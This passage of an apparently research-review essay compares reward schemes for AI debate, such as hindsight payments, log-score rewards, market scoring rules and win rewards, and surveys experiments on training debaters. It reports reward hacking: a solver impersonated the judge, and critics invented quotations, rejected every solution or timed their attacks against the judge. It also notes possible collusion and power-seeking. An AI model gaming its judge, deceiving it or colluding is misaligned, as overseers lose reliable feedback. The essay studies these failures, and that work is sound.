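| Scruples (dilemmas from online forums) | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.00 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

The figures are average changes in percentage points, and results varied a lot across models and tests. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on all five tests, while the two open-weight GPT models each got worse on four. Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA comes from its largest model, which improved by 17 points. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

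We can learn little about the reward itself from these results, because nobody trained a model on it. Gho and colleagues only prompted the trader to move the number, and the first model was estimating the right answer, with no judge whose final belief it had to predict. The baseline was the model's first attempt, so some of the improvement could come from trying the question again. They report accuracy up to 8% higher than with AI debate, but give no breakdown by model or test. They assume that both models take part in good faith, and leave open how well the method would work if the trader tried to deceive.

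### A partial claim and its missing context

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) ask who can assess the value of information, considering both people who buy it and people who rate an AI model's output. Before hearing a message, a buyer can only estimate its value by averaging over everything it might contain, but after hearing it, the buyer can apply DeGroot's formula and subtract the price. Economists have long worried about the first stage, because a buyer who inspects information before paying has already received it for free. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model read the information and decide whether to buy it on the buyer's behalf.

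Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that inspection is not enough, because the buyer still doesn't know what the seller left out. In their example, the buyer is a judge who has a credence of 0.1 that some event will happen and whose payoff is the log score. The seller knows a striking fact that raises the credence to 0.4, and some context that brings it back down to 0.2. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare how much the judge's score improves if the event happens, which is 2 bits with the striking fact alone and 1 bit with the full account. Their own formula for value after inspection instead averages over both outcomes, using the judge's new credence. It therefore equals the belief shift, which is 0.45 bits for the striking fact alone and 0.06 for the full account. On either calculation, the seller earns more by leaving out the context.

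Now suppose that a second speaker supplies the context, and that the judge waits until the end to reward anyone. The judge averages each change in log score under the final credence of 0.2, which amounts to using Duersch and Catanach's formula with the final belief as the standard. The partial claim earns

0.2 log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 log₂(0.6/0.9) = 0.40 − 0.47 = −0.07

and the correction earns

0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) = −0.20 + 0.33 = +0.13.

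| Message | Credence | Entropy drop (bits) | Belief shift, paid at once (bits) | Paid in hindsight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial claim | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.50 | +0.45 | −0.07 |
| Correction | 0.4 to 0.2 | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Total | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.25 | +0.58 | +0.06 |

The hindsight payments add up to 0.06 bits, which is the belief shift from 0.1 straight to 0.2. Both payments use the final credences as weights, so the intermediate credence of 0.4 cancels out, as it would under any fixed standard. What remains is

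0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.9) = +0.06.

The speakers therefore cannot increase the total reward by pushing the judge's credence up and down. DeGroot calls such rewards retrospective information and proves the same result for every decision problem. If the judge had to pick the likelier side, neither message would earn a reward, because the credence never crosses 0.5.

DeGroot also proves that a judge who updates by Bayes' rule expects that hindsight, on average, will not change a message's value. In the full version of the example, a judge who has heard only the striking fact sees a one-in-three chance that the context will lower the credence to 0.2 and a two-in-three chance that it will raise it to 0.5. The hindsight payments in those two cases are −0.07 and +0.71 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, they average 0.45 bits, the same as the immediate payment. So the judge has no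 reason to think 0.45 is too generous, and only the seller, who already knows the context, can see that it is.

### Rewarding each speaker in hindsight

For information markets, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let the buyer also buy information about the information on offer. They imagine someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One message on offer is that legumes are toxic, another is that rice is unhealthy, and a third is that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who used the third message only to decide which of the other two to buy, and then forgot it, would end up eating rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's protocol therefore lets the buyer keep everything they buy. They prove that, before any offers arrive, the buyer can expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that relies only on information the buyer has paid for.

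The first method suits sellers who already have the information. An AI model in training has to use compute to generate each argument, so the researchers propose a second method, the marginal value mechanism. Copies of one AI model, all with the same knowledge, speak in turn. After each message, the judge records what they would now do. The process ends when the next copy expects to gain nothing by speaking. The judge then uses everything said to estimate how much each change of plan improved the decision. Each speaker's reward is that amount minus a penalty for the compute its message used. If the payoff is the log score and there is no penalty for messages, these rewards are the hindsight payments in the table.

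Suppose the copies in the fact-checking case know only those two facts. If the first speaker states only the striking fact, it earns −0.07 bits, because the next speaker will add the context and earn +0.13. Saying nothing earns zero. Stating both facts earns +0.06, so the first speaker should state both, which leaves the others with nothing to add.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise this in a theorem about subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every speaker's strategy is the best available at every point the exchange could reach. They call a message inextensible if every worthwhile reply to it could meet a further reply, and so on, until the original message stands. According to the theorem, the first speaker gives the inextensible message that seems most valuable to the judge when the judge has just heard it, and everyone else stays silent.

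The proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that the first message cannot be part of an equilibrium if the second speaker could gain by replying, but an equilibrium can include a profitable reply. The proof needs to show instead that the first speaker would have preferred to say everything itself, and there is a simple argument for this. Any speaker can earn zero by staying silent, so no later speaker accepts a loss. If the first speaker says everything the others would have said, it therefore collects their rewards as well as its own, as long as later speakers respond to what has been said and not to who said it.

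The definition of "inextensible" also needs fixing. It counts any reply worth zero or more as an extension, and an empty reply is worth zero, so no message is inextensible. Requiring an extension to have positive value would fix this. A harder problem is that the definition is modeled on debate, where a successful counterargument always hurts the previous speaker. Here, a third message can be useful without reducing the second speaker's reward, yet the proof treats it as a rebuttal. The first speaker still seems to have an incentive to give a full account, but the exact description of the equilibrium remains unproved.

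### When the truth costs too much to defend

Even if the theorem holds, the speakers may not tell the judge what matters most, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with their own counterexample. A judge must choose between options 0 and 1 and initially favours 0, but option 1 is better by one point. Two messages are easy to produce. The first gives a good reason to choose 1, and the second seems to refute it. A third message refutes the second, but producing it carries a 100-point penalty.

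If the first speaker gives the good reason, the next speaker gives the refutation and the judge returns to option 0. In hindsight, the judge thinks the first message made the decision worse and the second corrected it, so the first speaker loses about a point and the second gains about a point. The first speaker would lose 100 points by defending its message and win back only one. It therefore says nothing, and the judge chooses the worse option. All the copies know that option 1 is better, including the one that would have earned a reward for the misleading refutation.

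The 100 points could stand for the effort of a long technical proof or for hours of the judge's attention. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed some measure of how hard the right answer is to defend, but they have not done so. A proof would reassure a judge more on questions with short, checkable answers than on questions where objections are easy to make and replies are long.

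### The last speaker

Rewarding a claim in hindsight also requires someone to speak after it. If the fact-checking exchange stopped after the partial claim, the final credence would be 0.4 and the claim would earn its full 0.45 bits. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of speakers, and warn that any fixed number of speakers could collude to raise their joint reward. In a training run, however, the exchange has to end at some point.

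*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) addresses the same problem for human forecasters. Each forecaster sees the earlier predictions, has some private evidence and states a probability. After every prediction the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Each of the others is paid by the same logarithmic formula as in the fact-checking case, based on how much their prediction improved on the previous one when both are scored against the final prediction. If everyone ignores their evidence and repeats the same number, these payments are zero.

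Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market. A forecaster who lies will mislead the next forecasters, but if enough others follow with their own evidence, the final prediction ends up close to the truth and the liar loses money. The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same prior and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Debaters trained from a single model would probably fail the last condition. They are likely to share evidence and mistakes, so a later debater might repeat an early error instead of correcting it.

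## The case for rewarding only gains that outcomes confirm

Srinivasan and colleagues designed their market for questions that nobody can settle. But events settle many other questions, and a training system can then compare the judge's credence with what happened. On this view, information is whatever improves prediction, so the system should reward each contribution by the change it makes in the judge's log score, calculated once the answer is known.

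### Gains and losses

Suppose a debater moves the judge's credence in a claim from 0.6 to 0.8. The debater earns log₂(0.8/0.6) = +0.42 bits if the claim is true and log₂(0.2/0.4) = −1 bit if it is false. The judge's entropy falls by 0.25 bits either way.

This reward also gives the debater a reason not to overstate its case. The table shows the expected reward for a debater whose own credence is 0.8 if it moves the judge to different credences.

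| Judge moves from 0.6 to | Entropy drop (bits) | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average the debater expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.42 | −1.00 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.58 | −2.00 | +0.07 |
| 0.99 | +0.89 | +0.72 | −5.32 | −0.49 |

A debater rewarded for reducing the judge's entropy would push the judge as close to certainty as it could. A debater rewarded by the log score does best by bringing the judge to the probability the debater itself believes, for the same reason that a forecaster scored this way does best by reporting what they believe.

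For a judge who updates by Bayes' rule, this reward still averages out to the expected information gain. But a debater whose fluent arguments make the judge more confident in any claim, true or false, will lose heavily on the false ones. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023) gives the same reward to speakers who take turns writing on a shared blackboard, in a model of how parts of the brain combine what they sense.

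The drawback is that this reward is noisy. The debater in the first row loses one bit one time in five, even though it has done nothing wrong. It would need about 75 independent questions of this kind before its average reward was two standard errors above zero, whereas the belief shift would give it 0.13 bits every time. The losses are also unbounded, since a judge who is certain of a false claim has a log score of minus infinity. The Brier score avoids this but, as we'll see, it can change when debaters have an incentive to speak.

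### Market scoring rules

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the speaking contests judged by a betting market, also worked out how to divide such a reward among many people. He introduced the market scoring rule in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and developed it in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A patron posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. Whoever does so receives the score of their new number and pays the score of the one they replaced. Anyone who disagrees with the current number therefore expects to profit from changing it, while someone who agrees can leave it alone and lose nothing.

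Suppose the starting probability is 0.6, Alice raises it to 0.8, Bob lowers it to 0.7, and the claim proves true. Alice earns 0.42 bits and Bob loses 0.19. The patron pays the difference, 0.22 bits after rounding, which is the same amount the patron would have paid for a single move from 0.6 to 0.7. As with the hindsight payments, the intermediate probabilities cancel out.

Hanson says the patron's expected payment equals the drop in entropy from the first distribution to the last. This is correct on average over the market's possible final distributions. For a particular final distribution, the expected payment equals the belief shift.

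Debaters make arguments and leave the probabilities to the judge, unlike traders in a prediction market, who state probabilities themselves. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) proposes a market that separates these two roles. "Information agents" share relevant knowledge in ordinary language, for instance that a candidate's staff seem motivated. "Probability agents", such as a retired campaign manager with no inside knowledge, then move the estimate. When the outcome is known, each information agent earns the change in score that followed its statement, and the probability agents earn their own scores for moving the estimate well. With debaters as the information agents and a judge in place of the probability agents, this is a debate that rewards confirmed gains. Conitzer describes the procedure but does not analyse how strategic speakers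 would behave in it.

This rule still rewards an opponent for correcting misleading arguments. If one debater misleads the judge into lowering its probability for a true claim from 0.6 to 0.3, that debater loses 1 bit, and an opponent who restores the probability to 0.6 earns that bit. However, a debater assigned to the false side can earn a reward only by helping the judge reject that side, so assigning sides would serve little purpose.

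### An AI that improves its operator's forecasts

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, come closest to proposing this reward for an AI system that talks to a person. Their basic design is a theoretical agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which ends before the operator opens the door, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. But it does gain from giving the operator convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

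In one variant, Cohen and colleagues replace the operator's approval with a test of the operator's forecasts. They call a statement "enlightening" if it helps people make better predictions.

1. The AI and the operator exchange messages.
2. At the end, a text describes a hypothetical event and the operator enters a credence that it will happen.
3. A log records which of the events from earlier episodes turned out true or false.
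4. The AI uses the log to forecast how the new event will turn out, and chooses its messages to maximise the operator's expected log score.

The AI does not have to wait for each event, because it uses its own forecast in place of the outcome when it chooses what to say. The log keeps that forecast tied to actual outcomes. The AI maximises the log score rather than the change in it, but the incentive is the same because nothing the AI says can alter what the operator would have believed without the conversation.

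An AI with this goal could cheat by making its predictions come true. In *Issues In Information Market Design*, Hanson considers a person who sells a drug company's shares and then poisons its product. He knew of no documented case of anyone profiting this way. Cohen and colleagues deal with this problem by having the AI forecast the log as a plain sequence, as if its own actions had no effect on it, so it never considers rigging the log. But the AI will then misjudge events that its messages do affect. If it warns the operator of a fire and the operator prevents it, the log will record the warning as false.

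A more serious danger, which Cohen and colleagues admit, is that without the sealed room the AI would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction. A reward for improving the judge's score does not by itself rule out replacing the judge.

The variant has one AI and no opponent. The paper also describes a debate between two AIs in a sealed room, but there the operator's yes or no decides the reward. The design is far too demanding to run on any computer, and the proofs only cover the basic agent.

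### When to speak

When several speakers are rewarded turn by turn, each has to decide when to reveal what they know. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) answers this question for prediction markets that use a proper scoring rule. In the paper, two pieces of information are substitutes if each is less valuable once you have the other, and complements if each is more valuable once you have the other. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither alone helps much in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

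Suppose Alice speaks, then Bob, then Alice again, and between them they reveal everything. The total reward is then fixed, so Alice earns more when Bob earns less. Bob earns whatever his information adds to what Alice has already said. If their information is substitutable, anything she reveals first reduces his share, so she should reveal everything in her first turn. Revealing complementary information first would increase his share, so in that case she should say nothing until her second turn.

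Chen and Waggoner prove this for any number of traders and any trading order. With substitutes, traders reveal their information as soon as they can in every equilibrium. With complements, they wait as long as they can in every equilibrium where traders also respond rationally to unexpected moves. Conversely, if the information is not substitutable, there is some trading order in which no such equilibrium has everyone revealing as early as possible, and if it is not complementary, there is some order in which none has everyone waiting as long as possible. The theorems assume that traders share a prior, update by Bayes' rule and can work out what others know from the probabilities they state. The definitions of substitutes and complements are also strict, requiring the value to fall (or rise) even when a trader reveals only part of a piece of information or blurs it with noise.

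Suppose two debaters hold copies of a memo proving that the manufacturer knew of the defect, and the judge starts at a probability of 0.5. The first debater to produce the memo moves the judge to certainty and earns 1 bit, while the other earns zero because there is nothing left to add.

Hanson's example of the opposite extreme is a man suspected of murdering his wife. One person knows that the murderer was left-handed, and another knows that the husband is right-handed. Suppose the judge has a credence of 0.5 that the husband is guilty and thinks one person in ten is left-handed. Either fact alone leaves the credence at 0.5, because each is equally likely whether or not he did it, but the two together clear him. The first speaker therefore earns zero and the second earns 1 bit, whichever fact comes first.

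If both debaters expect this, neither has a reason to start. Kong calls the result a false consensus, in which the speakers stop because none expects an immediate gain, although together they know the answer. The myopic trader that Hubinger wanted for market making would not wait strategically for a better moment, but a myopic debater with only half of the solution would expect no gain from offering it.

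A debater with two turns can earn more by lying first than by waiting. Conitzer describes a trader who bets against his own information, lets another trader draw the wrong conclusion and then profits by correcting the price. In the murder case, Alice could falsely say that the murderer was right-handed. If Bob believes her, he reports that the husband is right-handed too, which raises the credence in guilt to 0.53. Alice then tells the truth, which clears the husband. She earns 1.08 bits and Bob loses 0.08. If she had told the truth at the start, she would have earned nothing and Bob would have earned 1 bit. A judge who remembers the lie may not believe the correction, which gives some protection that an anonymous market lacks.

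The scoring rule also affects when it is best to report. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, consider an event with a prior probability of 2% and a series of independent reports, each right 80% of the time. Under a quadratic rule like the Brier score, the third report earns the most on average, so someone who expects to be first does better to wait. Under the log score, the first report earns 0.0234 bits, the second earns 0.0221, and each later report earns less than the one before.

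The log score has this property whenever the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. Earlier evidence makes the next finding easier to predict on average, so the judge learns less from it. Debaters with such evidence therefore have a reason to present it early. But a debate consists largely of replies, which depend on what they answer. Bob's point about expedited passports is no use to the judge until someone mentions the passport. Chen and Waggoner also show that for some sets of facts, no decision problem, or equivalently no scoring rule, makes the facts substitutes.

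### Dividing the credit

One fix is to give each debater a single turn, so that they can't choose when to speak. But the first speaker in the murder case still earns nothing, and so has no reason to look for the fact. Conitzer compares several ways of dividing the reward, which give very different results in the two extreme cases, each of which contains 1 bit of information in total.

| Reward rule | Two copies of one fact (first, second speaker) | Two facts that work only together (first, second speaker) |
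|---|---|---|
| Score each contribution alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Score in order of speaking | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average over all orders | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Score each as if it came last | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value from game theory. It always distributes exactly the total gain, and each participant expects to do best by reporting truthfully if the others do. If everyone is instead scored as if they came last, truthful reporting is best even for someone who knows what the others will say, but the patron may pay twice for one bit or pay nothing for it. Conitzer also considers giving everyone the reward for the whole group's information, but then a debater who stays silent earns as much as one who solves the case.

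These results assume that everyone reports at the same time, but debaters who take turns can repeat each other's evidence. Under the averaging rule, a debater who had never seen the memo could hear it from the opponent, repeat it and earn half a bit. If the rule scored everyone as if they came last, repeating the memo would earn nothing but would wipe out the opponent's reward. Debaters could submit their evidence in writing before hearing each other, though they would then need separate turns for rebuttal.

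Both rules also require credences that the judge never formed. With ten contributions, averaging over their orders requires the judge's credence after each of 1,024 subsets, and scoring each contribution as if it came last requires eleven credences. Designers can rerun a model judge on each subset, but a person can't forget an argument. Human judging would therefore need new people for each subset, and differences between them would add noise to the rewards.

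Schoenebeck and colleagues account for time directly. They add up the market's score over the whole period, giving less weight to later moments, and pay each participant the difference between that total and what it would have been without that participant's report. Suppose one debater produces the memo on turn 1 and the other produces its own copy on turn 2. The first earns credit only for the one turn in which the judge knew sooner. The method is meant to address "courtsiders", spectators who send tennis results to gamblers a few seconds ahead of the broadcast and take the whole profit for information that everyone is about to get.

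They prove that this market has an equilibrium in which participants report truthfully and immediately and put in the right amount of effort. The proof requires that each participant report only once and that the participants' evidence be equally reliable and independent given the outcome. It therefore doesn't cover the murder case, where the two facts matter only because of how they are connected.

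### Claims that never resolve

All of these rules need a known answer. Hanson limits information markets to topics "where truth can be determined later", and whether the manufacturer acted wrongly is not such a topic. We may learn what the manufacturer knew and how many people its product injured, but no later event will show that selling the product was wrong.

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) try to resolve a question without an external answer, using the evidence that participants submit. In their main example, the question is which of several language models is best at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes after a fixed number of pieces and picks a winner at random, with higher odds for options that more of the evidence supports. If 60% of the evidence supports one option and 40% supports the other, and the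 randomness setting is 0.1, the first option wins 88% of the time. A language model checks submissions, and participants can stake money to dispute its decisions. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence or misstating a belief.

This works for test questions because a model either answers one correctly or doesn't. For a moral claim, a checker would have to decide whether each reason counts for or against it. The market would then reward participants for predicting how many reasons on each side the checker accepts. A debater could move the judge towards that count without bringing the judge closer to the truth.

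The more promising reply is to tie the reward to the factual premises of a moral argument. Whether the manufacturer should recall the product depends partly on how many people the defect will injure, how many owners would respond to a recall, and how much the recall would cost. Debaters could earn the change in the judge's log score on each of these questions. Whether to measure premises or verdicts remains a separate problem.

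Premises about what a decision would cause are harder to check against outcomes, because only one decision gets made. Hanson recommends asking about important outcomes conditional on the decision, such as whether moving troops out of a country would make an interruption of its oil supply more likely. A bet on injuries after a recall pays only if there is a recall, so if the manufacturer keeps selling, debaters earn nothing for what they taught the judge about the effects of a recall.

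Someone also has to choose the premises, and that choice already favours some moral views. A list of injuries and costs leaves out whether the manufacturer had promised its customers a safe product. That fact could be added, but whether the promise matters more than the cost of a recall is the moral disagreement itself, and a debater who made a good argument about it would earn nothing under this reward.

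## The case for keeping victory as the reward

A win reward requires only a verdict, so it works on questions that no later event will settle. Nobody has to list hypotheses, record the judge's prior or predict what the judge might learn. Supporters also argue that measuring information is unnecessary, because debaters who want to win will provide it anyway.

### What opponents do for the judge

In the example of the ten memos, a debater who shows only the five incriminating ones moves the judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.97. If the opponent then produces the other five, the credence returns to 0.5. A reward for reducing the judge's uncertainty would penalise the opponent for doing this. If each debater's reward is the judge's final credence in its side, the opponent gains 0.47. The further one debater misleads the judge, the more the other can gain by correcting the judge's mistake.

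When victory is the reward, the two debaters' rewards also always add up to the same total, so they cannot both gain from misleading the judge. Debaters rewarded for shifting the judge's beliefs could both gain by pushing the judge back and forth. The argument depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw in a misleading claim and on the judge recognising it.

### When competing persuaders reveal the truth

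Economists study this kind of competition in models where each speaker chooses what evidence to produce. Suppose the judge has a credence of 0.3 that the manufacturer knew of the defect, and will rule against it at 0.5 or more. A prosecutor acting alone could commission a report designed to implicate every manufacturer that knew and three in seven of those that did not. Such a report would implicate the manufacturer 60% of the time, each time raising the judge's credence to exactly 0.5, so the prosecutor would win 60% of cases even though the manufacturer knew in only 30%.

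If the manufacturer's lawyer can commission a report too, the lawyer can hold the prosecutor to 30% by choosing a perfectly accurate one. The prosecutor can secure 30% in the same way, so neither can do better than if the truth came out. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove the stronger result that with two possible answers, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium, as long as the persuaders' expected payoffs depend at all on what they reveal. If some of the truth stayed hidden, one persuader could gain by switching to a more extreme experiment.

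That condition rules out one natural reward, the judge's final credence. A Bayesian judge's posteriors average out to the prior, so a debater rewarded this way would expect the same reward from every experiment and have no incentive to reveal anything. Giving the entire reward to the side whose credence is above 0.5 does provide the guarantee, but it ignores how far above 0.5 that credence is.

The other conditions are demanding. The persuaders choose their experiments before seeing any results, and can make them perfectly accurate without giving anything up. The judge sees every result and knows how each experiment works. These conditions don't describe a debater who has already read the files and picks quotations for their effect. Ravindran and Cui find that the judge still nearly always learns the truth if persuaders start with a limited amount of private information. But if only a few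 kinds of experiment are available, competition can leave the judge less informed. Ravindran and Cui build on 2017 work by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, which showed that competition never reduces the information revealed in equilibrium if persuaders can correlate their experiments with one another's in any way they like.

People reveal somewhat less information than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), adding a second persuader increased the total information revealed and the receiver's earnings, but the persuaders still held some information back.

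### Why advocates search harder

These models assume that producing evidence takes no effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies how to pay people to look for it. A decision maker can choose policy A, choose policy B or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for either policy, and if both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the status quo is best. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the assumptions that nobody can verify how hard an agent searched, and that a contract cannot refer to the evidence even though the decision maker can see it. Pay can therefore depend only on the decision.

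Suppose that each search costs an agent 1 unit and finds evidence 30% of the time. With two advocates, each wins if it finds evidence and its opponent does not, which happens 21% of the time. A prize of 4.76 is just enough to make each advocate search, and the expected total payment is 2.

If a single agent earns a bonus for any change from the status quo, searching one side gives it a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 42%, because a second discovery would cancel the first. The bonus has to be 8.33 to make the second search worthwhile, and the expected payment is then 3.5. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would make the second search worthwhile.

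This argument supports rewarding victory only while information is hard to reward directly. If the decision maker could pay 3.33 for each piece of evidence, one agent would search for evidence on both sides, at an expected cost of 2. A reliable measure of information gain would therefore remove Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for basing pay on the decision. Opposing roles might still be useful, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to cases where pay depends on the information provided and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

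Beniers and colleagues identify a problem with rewarding only victory that matters for debates with several turns. Once the advocate for A has found evidence, the advocate for B can at best restore the status quo, and so has no reason to keep searching. Beniers and colleagues solve this by rewarding the status quo half as much as a win. A debater whose reward is the judge's final credence gets a partial reward like this automatically, but a debater who gets nothing when that credence is below 0.5 does not. The all-or-nothing reward therefore does worse in this model, although it does better in Ravindran and Cui's.

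The model also assumes that agents cannot forge or conceal evidence. Language models can easily do both.

### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater may produce an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot find the flaw in a reasonable time, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) address it by changing the rules for winning. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims. The other, Bob, either picks a sub-claim to debate further or shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim.

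In one example, a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers, so checking one of her cited papers at random will expose her at least a quarter of the time. If she instead cites 50 papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him win by pointing this out.

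Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. With three rounds like the first example, a single debate would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and repeating the debate would raise that chance. The proof assumes that the question can be divided into sub-claims in this robust way and that humans judge the smallest claims correctly.

### Training language models to win

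*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can help a judge. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. To measure how a single speech affected the reward, Arnesen and colleagues sampled two alternative speeches at each turn and played out the debate from both. A reward given at the end can therefore still provide feedback on every turn.

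On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training a "consultant" to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants quoted fewer. The training did not reward quotation, so this is good evidence that competition can produce informative arguments without anyone measuring the information.

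Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing the case for both answers, and rebuttal contributed less than the theory predicts. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% after reading one consultant. Debates with a single turn, and so no rebuttal, worked as well as debates with two turns.

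*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the win reward with stronger models at Google DeepMind. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains a model on another model's verdicts, and reward hacking means learning to earn those verdicts without doing the task. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether her answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her.

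Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and eventually did so in nearly every solution. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. She reached 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. The 2-point gain is small, but the stability matters more, because on questions with no known answer nobody could see accuracy start to fall and know to stop training.

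### Debaters still exploit the judge

Bob, the critic, pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. In early trials without a word limit on his critiques, he won almost every debate by writing at length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's shorter account with the same title, reports that accuracy collapsed in these trials. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also made subtle errors harder for him to explain. Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect, and Bob ended up equally adversarial whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to attack them.

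When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored most of the lost accuracy, which gives some support to the idea that opponents keep each other in check. A smaller project from the same year, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, used the same roles on easier problems. The solver improved, but the critic learned to condemn every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. With two turns, the critic learned to agree at first and attack in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

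How much it matters that a debater misleads the judge depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they don't mind if Bob tries to mislead the judge, as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who may lie. But if the debate itself is meant to inform a person, Bob's attempt to mislead is a failure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that the method works only if both debaters are trying to win, because AI systems that were already misaligned could collude against the judge.

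Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to a reward for confirmed gains, by training Bob to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Bob learned slowly, although he did learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded him for that directly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. Alice's solutions came from a fixed set here, so the result does not show that the win reward would have taught Bob more under the same conditions.

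In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how well the judge performs, without training any models. A strong model solved a problem and defended its answer, a copy of that model acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares these debates with the same exchange without a critic. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

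| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a significant gain, judges tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results are consistent with the assumption behind rewarding victory, which is that the judge can recognise a flaw when someone points it out. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

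### Demski's objection

The win reward can also fail when the judge isn't fooled. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objects that a judge who honestly sides with the likelier answer gives poor feedback. A debater earns nothing for a good argument that leaves the judge's opinion unchanged, or for catching the opponent in a lie, unless the lie shows that the opponent's answer is wrong.

Demski's example is a long sum like Shah's, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters should learn to state the sum of each half of the list, so that an opponent can challenge one of those sums. Early in training, they make so many mistakes that the judge has no reason to believe the sums, so a debater gains nothing by stating them. Late in training, the debater who answers first is usually right, so the judge trusts the first answer and discounts criticism of it. The first debater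 then no longer needs to justify the answer.

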